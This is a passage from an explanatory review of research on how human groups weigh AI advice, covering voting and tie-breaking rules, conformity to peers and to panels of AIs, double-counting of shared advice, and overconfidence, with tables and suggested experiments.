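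The procedure works well when the AI is at least about as accurate as the average person and makes different mistakes. But it also requires independent judgments, and members in the reoffending experiment had already seen the AI's prediction, so a pair that then used it to break a tie counted it twice. The pilot results imply that when COMPAS was wrong, people who had not seen its prediction gave the same wrong answer about 44% of the time. With COMPAS as tie-breaker, two such people would give the wrong answer in 69% of these cases, compared with 78% for two people who had seen the prediction.

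A group that wants the AI to have only one vote out of three should therefore collect the human votes first.

### When one correct member can win

"Truth wins", where a group adopts the right answer if any member has it, would give much better results than any of these voting rules. With COMPAS right in 56.7% of cases, a group of three would be correct about 91% of the time under "truth wins" and 59% of the time under majority rule. But "truth wins" requires the members with the right answer to be able to convince the rest.

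In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which an answer is demonstrably correct. Members must share a way of judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic. The group must have enough information to find the correct answer. Members who did not find it must be able to recognise it. Whoever did find it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is right.

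A logic puzzle can meet all four conditions. A prediction that someone will reoffend fails the second, because the profile does not contain the outcome. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, classes forecasts as judgment tasks, where nobody can prove an answer during the discussion. Members can still give good reasons to doubt the algorithm's advice, such as a defendant's short criminal record. But another member can accept the reason and still think the algorithm is right, and the member who turns out to be correct has no special way to convince the others.

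Many tasks fall between these extremes. Sometimes a group accepts the right answer only if at least two members have it, a pattern researchers call "truth-supported wins". Suppose each of four people independently has a 40% chance of solving a puzzle. At least one will solve it 87% of the time, but at least two will do so only 52% of the time. Requiring a second solver would therefore lower the team's accuracy by 35 percentage points.

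Groups do not always choose the right answer, even when a problem has one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares simulated groups with human ones, and found that only 41% of the human groups became more accurate and 24% reached full agreement. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the group-first teams also still had many wrong answers after discussion alone. Either nobody on the team had solved those puzzles, or somebody had but failed to persuade the others.

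When a group gets the right answer, the reason can also be unclear. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few studies have observed group discussions directly, so we don't know how often members with the correct solution demonstrate that it is correct. The group may accept it because the person proposing it sounds confident. Groups that decide this way would do much worse if their most confident member were repeating a wrong recommendation.

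What counts as demonstrably correct also depends on what the members believe. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment by Scott Tindale and others on the conjunction error, which means judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. (It cannot be more likely that a person is a bank clerk and plays chess than that the person is a bank clerk.) Groups of four answered such questions after each member had answered alone:

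| Members who were right alone | Groups that made the error |
|---|---|
| Four | 37% |
| Three | 58% |
| Two | 69% |
| One | 73% |
| None | 90% |

Most groups made the error even when three of the four members had been right. If groups adopted the right answer whenever at least one member had it, only the bottom row would have a high error rate. The wrong answer seems to have been easier to argue for, presumably because the detailed description sounds more plausible.

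Wrong AI advice could have the same advantage if members believe a computer is more objective than they are, or if the AI gives a persuasive explanation. A member who disagrees then has to find the flaw in the explanation as well as give a better answer. But a good explanation can also help a group recognise a correct answer that none of its members would have found.

The calculations and experiments suggest that groups are most likely to correct wrong advice when most members would reject it on their own, or when one member can prove it wrong and has time to do so. Groups are most likely to adopt wrong advice when nobody can check the answer, opinions are weak and divided, and the advice is the default if members cannot agree. The default is the easiest of these conditions to change, because a group can choose it before seeing any advice.

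### Data that would separate the rules

Overall reliance rates cannot show which rule a group used. Suppose that whenever members disagree, the group ends up with the AI's answer three quarters of the time, regardless of the group's size or which side has more members. With the same individual rates, this gives 68% for wrong advice and 76% for correct advice, exactly the observed figures. The match is less impressive because the three quarters was chosen to fit the data, but it shows that a quite different rule can fit at least as well as one based on majorities and tie-breaks.

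The two explanations predict different effects of group size. If groups of three follow the majority and pairs let the AI decide, pairs should follow wrong advice far more often than groups of three (78% of cases compared with 54.5%). Under the three-quarters rule, pairs should follow it slightly less often (65% compared with 71%). Chiang and colleagues could test this with their existing data by reporting results separately for pairs and groups of three, ideally counting the members present for each decision.

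A new experiment could test the rules more directly by asking members for a private opinion after they see the advice but before they talk. The most useful groups would be those of three in which only one member favours the advice:

| Rule | If the advice is wrong | If the advice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Reject | Reject |
| Truth wins | Reject | Follow |
| Advice wins any disagreement | Follow | Follow |

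At the rates in the reoffending experiment, this split would occur in about 35% of cases with wrong advice and 26% with correct advice, so a moderately large experiment would produce plenty of examples. Bigger groups are much harder to study. Kerr and colleagues calculated that comparing two conditions with 12-person juries, with ten juries for every possible starting split, would take 3,120 participants.

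The results might not carry over to other settings, because the way people communicate can change the decision scheme. Kerr and colleagues discuss an experiment in which groups of three chose between a safe option and a risky one. When the choice was about gains and the groups met face to face, a lone member who preferred the safe option prevailed in five groups out of six. When the groups communicated by computer, a lone member did so in one group out of four. The number of groups is tiny, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a rule found in a text chat also describes a committee meeting.

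Simulated groups are not yet a safe substitute for human groups. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, each AI agent started from the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people did, so a decision scheme estimated from them would have misrepresented how human groups handle disagreement.

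Researchers can also look at the discussion itself. Poole and Seibold, in *A Comparison of Normative And Interactional Explanations of Group Decision-Making*, tested Davis's model against one based on the interaction between members. If pairs that disagree usually adopt the AI's answer, their starting opinions would reveal the pattern, and their discussion would help show whether they found the advice convincing or just wanted to move on.

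## Conformity to peers and to several AI systems

A group member who drops an objection to AI advice may have changed their mind, or may only want to stop holding everyone up. Both are conformity, which means moving towards other people's view. Psychologists call it informational conformity when people treat what others think as evidence about the right answer, and normative conformity when they go along because others expect it and disagreeing has unpleasant consequences. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced this distinction.

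People who conform because they think the others probably know better may need to hear how often the AI is wrong, while people who conform despite thinking the others are wrong need an easier way to say so.

### Private and public answers

Researchers can tell normative from informational conformity by asking for an answer in front of the group and again in private. If a person backs the group's answer aloud but returns to their own in private, the conformity was normative. Informational conformity normally persists in private because the person now believes the group's answer. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open textbook, calls this "private acceptance".

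Deutsch and Gerard varied how public the answers were. They gave 101 students the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth. On 24 trials, each student learned that three other people had given the same wrong answer. Students who sat with the others and answered aloud copied an average of 7.08 wrong answers. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed a button copied 5.92, so most of the influence remained when answers were anonymous. That remaining influence may not all have been informational, because some students didn't realise that nobody could identify their answers.

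The researchers also told some students behind partitions that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students copied an average of 12.47 wrong answers, although doing so could only hurt their group's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned an obligation to the other members, while nobody mentioned one when there was no shared prize. Anonymous answers therefore do not remove normative pressure when people share a result, as members of a decision-making group do.

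Students copied others much less when they wrote down their own answer before seeing the others'. Among students who sat behind partitions and were not offered a prize, errors from copying fell from 5.92 to 1.37 when they wrote on paper, and to 3.90 when they wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that in Solomon Asch's line task, people made mistakes less than 1% of the time on their own, but gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time when everyone else in the room had agreed on it. With one partner who answered correctly, they made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter whose choice was worse than the majority's reduced the error rate to 9%. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the basic experiment without a dissenter and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when people were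 paid for correct answers.

It is less clear whether machines exert the same pressure. Deutsch and Gerard thought a computing machine could influence a judgment, but hardly in a normative way. According to *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), some later experiments found that people conform to groups of robots and others did not, perhaps partly because some tasks were more ambiguous than others.

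### One peer's opinion next to the AI's

Lu and colleagues tested how people use AI advice when they can also see what another person thinks. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. One condition showed only the AI's answer. The other three also showed the answer of a "peer", an online worker who had judged the same reviews earlier without the AI's advice. Participants did not talk with the peers, and the peers gave no reasons for their answers.

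The conditions differed in how often the peers agreed with the AI. The researchers picked three sets of peers from 34 workers: the three who agreed with the AI most (77% of the time), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least (30%). For each review, participants saw the answer of one worker from their assigned set.

Peers' opinions made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the accuracy formula for two-option tasks turns these figures into a loss of about 1.6 points:

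0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6

The experiment found no reliable difference in accuracy. With the same changes in reliance, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see what happened when the peer agreed or disagreed on a particular review. For a typical person and review, it implies these chances of following the AI (the peers here are those who agreed with it most):

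| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No peer opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agrees with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagrees with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A peer's disagreement reduced people's reliance on the AI by about as much when the AI was right as when it was wrong. A peer's agreement did not increase reliance, and when the AI was wrong, people followed it somewhat less after seeing a peer agree with it than if they had seen no peer. The researchers suggest that people may have judged the AI by how often peers agreed with it overall, so someone who had already seen several disagreements might trust it less even on a review where the peer agreed with it.

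In this experiment, a peer's disagreement with the AI was a poor sign that the AI was wrong. The agreement rates imply that the peers who agreed with the AI most still contradicted it on about 4.7 of the 20 reviews, and were right on only 2 of those. The peers who agreed least contradicted it on 14 and were right on fewer than 4. Participants got no explanation from the peer, which might have helped them tell good objections from bad ones.

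They also put little effort into their own judgment. The median participant finished in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. Every review was at least 280 words long, and few people can read that fast. The experiment therefore shows how hurried people combine two cues. This may be close to how online workers label data, but it is very different from how a careful jury or medical panel decides.

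A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same peer answers but told some participants that the answers came from another AI. The label made no detectable difference, which suggests that people treated the second opinion mainly as information. But participants would never meet the peer, so the peer could exert little social pressure. In two of the four conditions with second opinions, participants were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the AI's advice.

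### Second opinions on request

Unwanted disagreement seemed to cause part of the problem, so Lu and colleagues ran a third experiment. In it, 336 people saw either the AI's advice alone or the advice with a button for requesting a peer's opinion. Most people with the button never used it. Among those whose peers usually agreed with the AI, 31 (34%) used it at least once.

The researchers matched these 31 with similar people who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches (p = 0.009), while under-reliance did not rise significantly. Those who asked were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. When the available peers usually disagreed with the AI, those who asked showed less over-reliance but more under-reliance, as in the earlier experiments.

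The result for the 31 is encouraging but weak. People chose whether to ask, and those who did had less education and less knowledge of programming than those who didn't. Matching can balance the traits that researchers measured, but not others, such as how suspicious someone already was of the AI. Those who asked were also only slightly better than random at choosing when to ask, requesting an opinion on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right.

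Comparing everyone who had the button with everyone who didn't preserves the random assignment, but the result is less favourable. Under-reliance rose, and over-reliance did not fall reliably. In the condition with mostly agreeing peers, much of the rise in under-reliance may have come from people who never saw a second opinion, since those who asked for one showed no significant increase. If so, either the button itself made people doubt the AI or the groups happened to differ.

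### Seeing a view without discussing it

Unlike individuals, group members in the reoffending experiment learned what the others thought, exchanged reasons, and had to settle on one answer. Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of knowing another person's view, because participants could not question the peer and the peer never learned what the participants decided.

Seeing a peer's view reduced reliance on the AI, whereas Chiang and colleagues found that deciding in a group increased it. Knowing what others think therefore probably doesn't explain by itself why groups followed COMPAS more. The cause could be the conversation or the need to agree, including using the AI to break ties.

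However, the peers in the two experiments formed their views differently. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the peers had judged the reviews without the AI, so their answers contained independent information and often contradicted the AI's advice. The group members judging defendants had all seen the COMPAS prediction before they spoke, which probably left fewer disagreements to notice. To test the effect of discussion properly, researchers would have to compare people who discussed the cases with individuals who judged the same cases after reading the views of peers who had also seen the advice.

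### Panels of one, three or five AIs

Several AIs can also form a majority. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) assigned 260 online workers in Japan to receive advice from one, three or five AIs. Each worker made 50 predictions of one of three kinds: whether someone in 1990s US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a Broward County defendant would reoffend, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

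The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), though not always the same 35. A language model put the reasons for each prediction into plain sentences. Participants gave their own answer, read the AIs' predictions one at a time, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

Advice from three AIs improved accuracy more than advice from one AI in two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three (p = 0.012), and median accuracy on the dating task rose from about 64% to 68% (p = 0.002). These gains amount to one or two more correct answers out of 50. The number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task.

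Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task. Each condition had only 26 to 32 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain from five, and it does not establish that three is the ideal number. Participants with five AIs may also have been tired, because they had up to 250 explanations to read in a session meant to take about 50 minutes.

Even the highest average accuracy was below what a majority vote of more varied advisers could achieve. If the AIs' errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. But the AIs had learned from the same 500 examples and probably shared many mistakes, so the real majority was probably less accurate.

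### Unanimity, one dissenter and wide disagreement

How often people changed their minds depended much more on how the AIs split than on how many there were. The last three columns show how often participants switched to the majority's answer when their own first answer had been different. For comparison, the table also gives the chance that the majority is right if the AIs' errors are unrelated:

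| AIs for and against | Majority right, calculated | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

The calculated column depends only on the majority's margin. Each AI in the majority multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3, and each dissenting AI divides them by the same factor. People should therefore follow a unanimous panel more often than a divided one even if they feel no social pressure.

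Yet participants responded to more than the margin. In all three tasks, they switched to a 4-to-1 majority less often than to a 3-to-0 majority, although the margin is the same. They also followed a 3-to-2 majority less often than a single AI. This fits Asch's finding that dissent weakens a majority more than the number of dissenters would suggest. It is only a hint, because different people saw panels of different sizes and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test these comparisons.

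When all three AIs gave the wrong answer, participants whose first answer had been right kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one of the three AIs dissented, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. But dissent also made people less likely to follow good advice. On income, for example, they corrected a wrong first answer 90% of the time when all three AIs gave the right one, and 46% of the time when only two did.

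With five AIs, a single dissenter did not reliably help people keep a correct answer in any task. In the reoffending task, a dissenter mainly did harm. People corrected 68% of their mistakes when all five AIs were right, but only 35% when one dissented. In all three tasks, people were still more accurate after a 4-to-1 split than before seeing any advice. After a 3-to-2 split, their accuracy did not change reliably in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but a nearly even split may also contain little useful information.

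Nobody randomly assigned which cases the AIs disagreed on. The AIs tend to agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones, so people may have good reason to hesitate on the cases that divide the panel. Showing different people the same case with either a unanimous or a divided panel would separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of difficulty.

The income task shows why people should be careful about treating agreement among similar AIs as independent evidence. Participants who disagreed with three unanimous AIs deferred to them 84% of the time, but were then right in only 57% of those cases. If the AIs' errors had been unrelated, the AIs would have been right in about 88% of such disagreements.

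### Human-like panels and felt pressure

If people conform to AIs for social reasons, making the AIs seem more human might increase the effect. Tsuchiya and Baba gave another 88 people advice from three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. These participants' accuracy and reliance did not differ reliably from those of people who saw the plain panels. A separate check with 61 people confirmed that the new panels seemed more human. Participants with human-like panels felt more in control of their decisions on income and found the AIs more useful on dating, but the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

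Participants reported little pressure from any panel, averaging about 1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. For each of the nine combinations of task and panel size in the main experiment, the researchers tested whether people switched more if they felt more pressure and, separately, if they thought the AI was more intelligent than they were. Three of these 18 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Some people described social pressure in their comments, and others said they had simply counted votes. Overall, the evidence for informational conformity is stronger.

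The balance may differ for questions without a right answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people who discussed social issues with five AI agents reported more normative influence than those who talked to one, but no more informational influence. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt a contribution if they thought its author was an AI, and more willing if it was close to the group norm. But participants were guessing who was an AI, and they may have been quicker to suspect that an AI wrote a contribution if they disliked it.

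### What carries over to a group with one AI

Members of a group with a single AI adviser can easily mistake repetition for independent support. If three people read the AI's recommendation and endorse it, a fourth hears three people agreeing, although much of that agreement may come from the AI. The group can check this by asking how many of them would have given the same answer without the AI.

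The studies also suggest that one member's objection can noticeably weaken the AI's influence, even if the objection is wrong. Participants in the study by Lu and colleagues couldn't examine a peer's reasons, but a group can ask for them, and should do so before treating the disagreement as a sign that the AI has failed.

Neither experiment can show how often this would happen in a real discussion, because participants could disagree with everyone and move on to the next case. In a group that must agree, a lone dissenter has to persuade the others or give way, and holding out delays everyone. Deutsch and Gerard's results with a shared prize suggest that the pressure to conform would be stronger in such a group, though their students did not have to reach a joint answer either.

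Asking members privately whether they agree with the AI's answer, after the group has endorsed it, would help measure the pressure to conform. If many members reject the answer, the group's reliance on the AI's advice overstates how much its members believed it. If they stand by the answer, the advice or the discussion probably convinced them, although some may stick to it to appear consistent.

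## Why shared advice can raise a group's confidence

When the members of a group all repeat one AI's answer, their agreement may make them surer of it than the evidence justifies. Several experiments suggest that people are poor at allowing for this kind of repetition, but most of these experiments studied either people working alone or discussions without AI.

### How much agreement is worth

If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three wrong in 2.7%. They therefore agree in 37% of cases, and are right in about 93% of those. If all three instead copy one source that is right 70% of the time, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time.

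Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the three copy a shared source in some fraction *r* of cases and judge independently in the rest. The correlation between any two members' errors is then *r*, and the figures change like this:

| *r* | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 93% | 3 |
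| 0.3 | 56% | 81% | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 74% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 1 |

Sharing a source makes agreement more common but less informative. Members can see how often they agree, but they can't easily tell how much of the agreement comes from the source.

The last column answers a simple question: how many independent opinions would be worth as much as these three? For *n* people whose errors have correlation *r*, the formula is

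effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With three members and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 3/2.2, or about 1.4 effective opinions. A jury of twelve with the same correlation has only 1.6, and no group could have more than 1.7. The formula describes how much averaging reduces the error of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. Errors can also be correlated without copying, for example because everyone has read the same short profile of a defendant.

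A group can overcount the AI even if each member weighs it correctly. Suppose each of three members has a separate piece of evidence that makes answer A 60% likely, and an AI that is right 70% of the time recommends B. For one member, the odds in favour of B are

(0.4/0.6) × (0.7/0.3) = 1.56

which is a probability of 61%. Each member should therefore lean towards B. If the group then treats these as three independent opinions, it multiplies the odds together, gets 3.8, and becomes 79% sure of B. But that counts the AI's evidence three times. Counting it once gives

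(0.4/0.6)³ × (0.7/0.3) = 0.69

so B is only 41% likely, and the group should choose A. Had the members spoken before seeing the recommendation, all three would have said A.

### Correlation neglect and the MIT study

Correlation neglect is the failure to notice that two sources repeat the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes a test result into account, and so counts the result twice. The paper cites earlier research that found correlation neglect in laboratory experiments and in financial decisions. However, in one analysis it cites, correlation neglect improved the outcome of votes by leading voters to give evidence more weight relative to their own preferences.

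The same team developed this idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study that MIT announced on 30 November 2026. In the study's model, a person and an AI each have a set of clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person may account for the overlap fully, partly or not at all, and may trust the AI too little or too much.

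If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the model gives each a weight of 1/(1 + overlap). Together they count as 2/(1 + overlap) independent sources, which is the effective-number formula for two people. Someone who ignores the overlap gives both sources full weight. Both weights are then too large by the same factor, so the person still chooses the same answer but is too sure of it. For example, if the person and the AI are each 70% sure of "yes" and share half their clues, the person should end up 76% sure, but ignoring the overlap makes them 84% sure.

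Double-counting can also reduce accuracy when one source is better than the other. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time trusts the AI fully, already has 90% of the AI's clues, and doesn't allow for the overlap at all. In the model, the two together beat either one alone only if the AI is right between about 68% and 71% of the time. Outside that range, the more accurate of the two would do better alone. However, a weaker AI never lowers this person's accuracy by more than one percentage point, so double-counting harms calibration much more than accuracy.

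According to the theorem in the paper, when people ignore overlap completely, their accuracy with the AI can fall below their own accuracy alone or below the AI's, but not below both. The announcement reproduced in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* therefore overstates the danger when it claims that high overlap and strong correlation neglect make the team perform worse than either the person or the AI would alone.

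Kong and colleagues tested the model by reanalysing data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker got help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The reanalysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers who first answered alone and rated their confidence, then answered again after seeing the AI's response.

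| | Workers with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI help. GPT-4o alone was reliably more accurate than workers using it, but the difference between Llama alone and workers using Llama could easily be due to chance.

The main problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only 28.5% of the weight it should get under the model (95% confidence interval 24.6% to 32.2%). The data rule out complete correlation neglect, but they don't show how well people allowed for overlap between their own information and the AI's, because there was little of it. Workers already had only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's information and 13% of Llama's. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

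Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that picked whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers think this is because workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule could not.

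Workers may have appeared not to trust the AI partly because they didn't know how accurate it was on each question. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw its response but not that record.

The study therefore explains how double-counting could make people overconfident but doesn't show that it did so here. It also didn't test groups. When several people share one adviser, much of the overlap is between members, and the study can't show whether people would notice it.

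### Talking raises confidence more reliably than accuracy

Long before anyone studied AI advice, psychologists found that discussion can make people overconfident. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies, and in two of them people talked with others before making a final decision alone. Discussing sports predictions made people more confident, but it didn't improve their accuracy, their calibration, or their ability to tell which of their predictions were likely to be right.

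Many people who faced unanimous disagreement neither changed their choice nor lost confidence. If they had treated the discussion as evidence, they should have become less sure. Heath and Gonzalez suggest that discussion makes people surer because explaining a choice leads them to build a case for it. In the third study, people became more confident after building a case on their own. An AI that explains its recommendation could give every group member a ready-made case, although the study did not test this.

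The psychologist Janet Sniezek and colleagues found that groups' extra confidence is sometimes partly justified. In a 1989 experiment by Sniezek and Rebecca Henry, groups made more accurate estimates than individuals and gave narrower ranges for where the true value might lie. Collins reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out, so groups' ranges were too narrow by about as much as individuals' were. But 98% of participants believed that their group's judgments were in the more accurate half, though only half the groups could be.

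In other experiments by Sniezek, people made a decision after hearing from several advisers. In one, reviewed in *Confidence and uncertainty in casework decisions* (Tibrewal and Poertner, 2000), some of these people knew nothing about the question and had to rely entirely on the advice. They were the most confident of all when their advisers agreed, but they were less accurate than people who used their own knowledge. Group members who can't judge an AI's answer are in a similar position, because other people's agreement may be all they have to go on.

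The review also describes a 1999 study in which more confident people looked for less information. If agreement with an AI makes a group overconfident, the group may stop looking before it finds the mistake.

Agreement can raise confidence even when it is a coincidence. In *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016) showed 16 pairs of men two brief displays and asked which contained a pattern with stronger contrast. Each man privately bet between 20p and £1 on his answer. The partners then saw each other's bets, talked, and placed a joint bet. They bet more when they had agreed and less when they had disagreed.

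On 50 of the 256 trials there was no such pattern, so the partners could agree only by luck, though they didn't know this. The effects of agreement and visual evidence added together, which suggests that agreement counted for about as much when there was no pattern as when there was one.

People may be surer of popular answers even without knowing that they are popular. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that confidence tracks how many people give an answer rather than whether it is right. Koriat (2015) reports that on questions most people got wrong, choosing the answer of a pair's more confident member was less accurate than relying on the weaker member. Letting the pair talk reduced accuracy further.

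A wrong AI recommendation could lead most people to miss a question they would otherwise get right. Confidence would then be a poor guide to which member the group should believe. Koriat's participants had no AI advice, so this is an extrapolation.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

The clearest evidence that wrong AI advice can make people overconfident comes from people working alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

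In the last three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
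| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the result was similar.

Unpaid participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Only Experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, average confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid participants and from 29.6 to 75.9 among unpaid participants.

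Payment helped a little in Experiment 2. With money at stake, people asked the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions rather than 5.44, and their accuracy with the AI was 17% rather than 10%. Still, the payment rule implies that people with the AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost 8 cents and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

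Accuracy fell partly because the researchers chose an AI that would mislead people. The rise in confidence is harder to judge, because more advanced models often answered most of the questions correctly and participants may have expected the same of this one. Confidence of 76 out of 100 would be reasonable with an adviser that is right about three quarters of the time. The experiments show that people failed to notice that their adviser was unreliable, but they don't show that people would be this overconfident with a good one.

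They also don't show what would happen in a group. If three people had each received the same wrong answer, they might have taken their agreement as confirmation. But one of them might also have remembered the film and corrected the others.

### Advice that conflicts with a first answer

AI advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems*. Each of the 440 participants talked briefly with another person and decided how much money to give them. Participants then predicted how much the other person had given in return, rated their confidence, and saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had set this estimate above or below each participant's prediction so that the two always conflicted.

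Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, especially if they rejected it and kept their own answer. However, every participant received advice, and some might have become less confident just from thinking about the prediction again.

The two findings are compatible. In the film experiments, the AI gave an answer to many people who had none, while in the money experiment it contradicted a prediction that everyone had already made. This fits the behavior of the betting pairs, who bet more after agreement and less after disagreement.

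The timing of advice could therefore affect a group's confidence as well as its accuracy. If members answer before they see a recommendation, those the AI contradicts may become less sure, and so may the group. That would help if the AI is wrong, but it could also make people doubt a correct recommendation.

### Whether anyone has shown the effect in groups

The claim that sharing AI advice makes groups overconfident is an inference from three findings: agreement makes people surer, discussion can raise confidence without improving accuracy, and individuals can become very confident in wrong AI advice. None of these experiments shows the overall effect. Each finding has reasonable support, but the effects may not simply add together. A person who is already 76% sure after reading the AI's answer has less room to become surer in a discussion, and a teammate may raise an objection.

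The most direct evidence gives the inference little support. In the reoffending experiment, Chiang and colleagues found that group members were reliably more confident than individuals only when they had correctly rejected the advice. The five-point scale may have been too coarse to detect smaller differences. The experiment also had no unaided groups, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the advice itself changed confidence.

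A better test would compare individuals and groups of three, each with and without AI advice. Everyone would first answer privately and state the probability that they were right. They would do so again after any advice, and once more after the group discussion or, for individuals, an equal period of thinking alone. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. The test would show whether advice raises overconfidence more in groups than in individuals.

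To show that sharing one adviser is the cause, the experiment also needs groups in which each member consults a different AI. The AIs should be equally accurate but make largely unrelated mistakes, and members should know whether they are all using the same one.

The most informative questions would be those on which the different AIs give the same answer. Every member would then see the same recommendation in both kinds of group, and only the number of sources behind it would differ. If each AI is right 70% of the time, three of them agreeing justifies about 93% confidence, while one AI's answer shown to three people justifies only 70%, leaving aside what the members themselves know. If both kinds of group were equally confident, members would be ignoring the correlation in the advice they received.

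If groups' average confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points, such an experiment would usually need about 140 groups of three (420 people) in each condition to detect a difference of 5 points.

An easier first test could use the film questions. In most of those experiments, the researchers had stored three wrong AI answers to each question and showed participants one at random. They could give some groups the same stored answer and others a mixture, using questions whose stored answers differ. If members who saw different answers were less confident and said "I don't know" more often, this would suggest that identical advice had made it harder for groups to notice how little they knew.

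## Whether discussion of AI advice makes groups more extreme

Discussion can change a group's views as well as its confidence. In group polarization, the members' average view moves further in the direction it already leaned. "Polarization" can also mean that people split into opposing camps, and *Knowledge through social networks* points out that the two meanings often conflict. Members usually agree more than before when the whole group moves to one end of a scale, but they agree less when it splits.

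Suppose groups of four rate a plan to put cameras in a park from 1 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), talk it over, and rate it again:

| | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average | Gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 to 8.5 | 2 to 1 |
| Splitting into camps | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 8, 9 | stays at 5.5 | 3 to 7 |
| Convergence | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | stays at 7 | 2 to 0 |

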